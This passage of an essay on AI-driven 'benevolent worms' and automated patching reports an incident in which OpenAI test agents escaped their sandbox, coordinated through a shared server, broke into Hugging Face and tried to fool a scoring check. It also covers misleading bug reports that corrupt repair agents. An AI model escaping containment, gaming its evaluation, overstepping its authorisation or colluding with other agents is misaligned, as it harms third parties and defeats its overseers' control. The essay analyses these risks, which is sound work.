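The danger that a worm will attack the wrong target looks different after July 2026, when AI agents escaped a security test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal server.

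OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet and used the server as a message board to share discoveries. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. By 12 July the agents had used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and had collected passwords for its databases and cloud accounts.

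Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials before it knew whose agents had broken in. On 20 July, about a week after the attack had peaked, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

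OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were trying to obtain the test's answers. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found instead that the agents could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 agents took part. OpenAI later said that its own version of the scoring system did not make the check the agents were trying to get past.

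None of these agents was trying to repair anything, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. It also traced some of the behaviour to earlier training that had rewarded cheating. A carefully trained repair agent might well stay within its limits. But the incident adds to Weaver and Ellis's objection. They worried about a worm with a wrong list of targets, which better information could correct, whereas OpenAI's agents misbehaved despite having the right information. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the service had nothing to do with its task, then cited the goal as a reason to continue. Another paused before running unauthorised code, until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

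A repair agent would also face tasks it couldn't complete, which is one of the conditions that OpenAI blames. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many old devices can't be repaired, so an agent whose job was to secure every device it found would keep meeting impossible tasks. Its author would also see much less of what it did than OpenAI saw of its own agents. OpenAI owned the computers running the test and still took a week to notice the behavior.

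### Can AI write a patch that works?

Welchia could fetch its patch from Microsoft, but an agent that repairs unsupported devices would have to write its own. The evidence that AI can do this is encouraging but mixed. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems competed to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. The systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a system called PatchAgent repaired over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities. It also cites a finding that leading agents are better at patching than at exploiting.

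Repair agents do worse under stricter tests. A repair can close a hole by breaking the feature it was in, so a good test checks both that the attack fails and that the software still works. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that even the best repair agents had low success rates when they had to pass both kinds of test. *PatchBench* (2026) rigorously tested commercial agents and top systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, and still found important technical limitations. It also notes that models may have memorised published patches from their training data. An unsupported router has no official patch for a model to memorise, so scores on well-known flaws probably overstate how well an agent would do there.

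The need to keep a service running also affects the results of live contests. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between attacking and defending agents, in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities and the attackers got in through 28.3%. When the defenders also had to keep their services available and prevent every intrusion, their lead was no longer statistically significant. The paper considers this hopeful because the attackers had not pulled ahead. But availability matters most to the owner of a machine that a stranger wants to repair.

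A failed repair may also go unnoticed. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that letting a program continue past an attack can be worse than letting it crash, for example if the repair lets the attacker skip the login check. A household would notice if its router stopped working, but not if the router's login page stopped checking passwords.

Testing the repair on one camera of each model would reduce these risks, but Madhavapeddy and colleagues want AI to vary the software on each device so that no single exploit works everywhere. A repair that works on one camera may then fail on the next. To limit the damage, they propose using hardware and operating system protections to confine new code, and keeping earlier versions of stored data that can be restored. Many cheap old devices probably lack these features.

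Attackers can also interfere with the repair itself. In an experiment described in the 2025 survey, researchers' misleading bug reports led repair agents to write patches that passed the usual tests but added new security holes. An agent spreading through strangers' machines would read text that anybody might have left there, including the criminals whose malware it was meant to remove.

University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* gives weak passwords and careless settings as examples of weaknesses that need no patch. An agent could change a weak password, but it would then have to tell the owner the new one, and it has no safe way to contact the owner when it has only a network address.

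### Who answers for the agent?

Using AI does not change the objections about consent and law. Even a better patch alters a system without the owner's agreement, and breaking in to install it is the same offence whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when an agent chooses its actions as it goes. Welchia did only what its author had programmed, even if the consequences surprised everyone, whereas with an agent, nobody may have decided that a particular camera should go offline. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which proposes built-in defences for AI agents, discusses a defence that wrongly "kills" something harmless, and says that the question of who is responsible remains open. An author is still unlikely to escape blame by saying that the agent made the decision. Recklessness can be enough for a conviction, and anyone who released such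 an agent after July 2026 would struggle to argue that they could not have known it might exceed its task.

The same paper warns that heavy use of automatic defences could speed up the development of attacks, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and that only well-funded users might be able to afford the defences. The second concern also applies to antibotty networks, because the old devices that most need protection are often in homes with no newer machine that can run a capable model and check them.

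### AI repair with permission

Most of these problems shrink when the owner or maker does the repairs. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. No one has to break into a system, and the people who receive a proposed fix know the code and can reject it. Madhavapeddy thought the restricted release was right, although he was "a little grumpy" that he could not use the model on his own open-source projects.

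He also called Glasswing a good first step that was not enough, and his reason is sound. A fix in a maintained program protects only the devices that install the update. The others stay vulnerable, and the published patch shows attackers the flaw. The Toronto worm's success with newly published flaws suggests that an agent could use this information quickly. So as maintained software gets fixed more effectively, neglected devices may become more exposed, at least for a while. This is the strongest argument for doing something about those devices, though not necessarily with a worm.

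Organisations can already use agents on their own networks. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses, which would make it a version of Aitel's nematode with a language model inside. It could handle machines that a fixed exploit would miss, but the owner would need barriers outside its reach, such as strict network divisions. Hugging Face used AI in a safer role, to sort security alerts, which helped detect the July intrusion, and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. Anyone writing a benevolent worm would probably meet the same refusals.

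Even owners who choose their own defences are cautious about letting them act alone. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) notes that security professionals have hesitated to adopt self-healing systems, mainly because they fear the systems will disrupt the services they protect.

When a maker can still update its products, one report may be enough to get a flaw fixed. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used Anthropic's Claude Code to work out how his robot vacuum cleaner communicated with its maker, DJI, so that he could steer it with a game controller. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that he gained access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums, including their cameras and microphones. He and the news site The Verge told DJI, which issued a patch within days, although some other flaws he had found took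 longer to fix. A benevolent worm could hardly have fixed the flaw faster, and it would have had to enter devices in thousands of homes.

Warnings can also work for software that no single maker controls. In *Would you still love me if I was a White Hat Tool?*, the web developer Lou (January 2026) described finding a worm on a server that Lou's team ran. An AI model had evidently written the worm, which broke into websites through a flaw in the web framework React and installed mining software. Lou disabled the part that copied the worm to new machines, redirected its reports to Lou's own address and let it run for about 14 hours. It checked 318,000 sites and found 12 that were still vulnerable. Lou emailed every owner with a working address, and one replied within five minutes and updated the site immediately.

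This is close to the "red flag" worm that one of Schneier's readers had suggested, but Lou's program stayed on one machine, so Lou could stop it at any time and no warning depended on a stranger's computer. It still carried some legal risk. The original worm tested each site by trying to run a harmless command on its server. If Lou kept that test, the command ran on the 12 vulnerable sites without their owners' permission.
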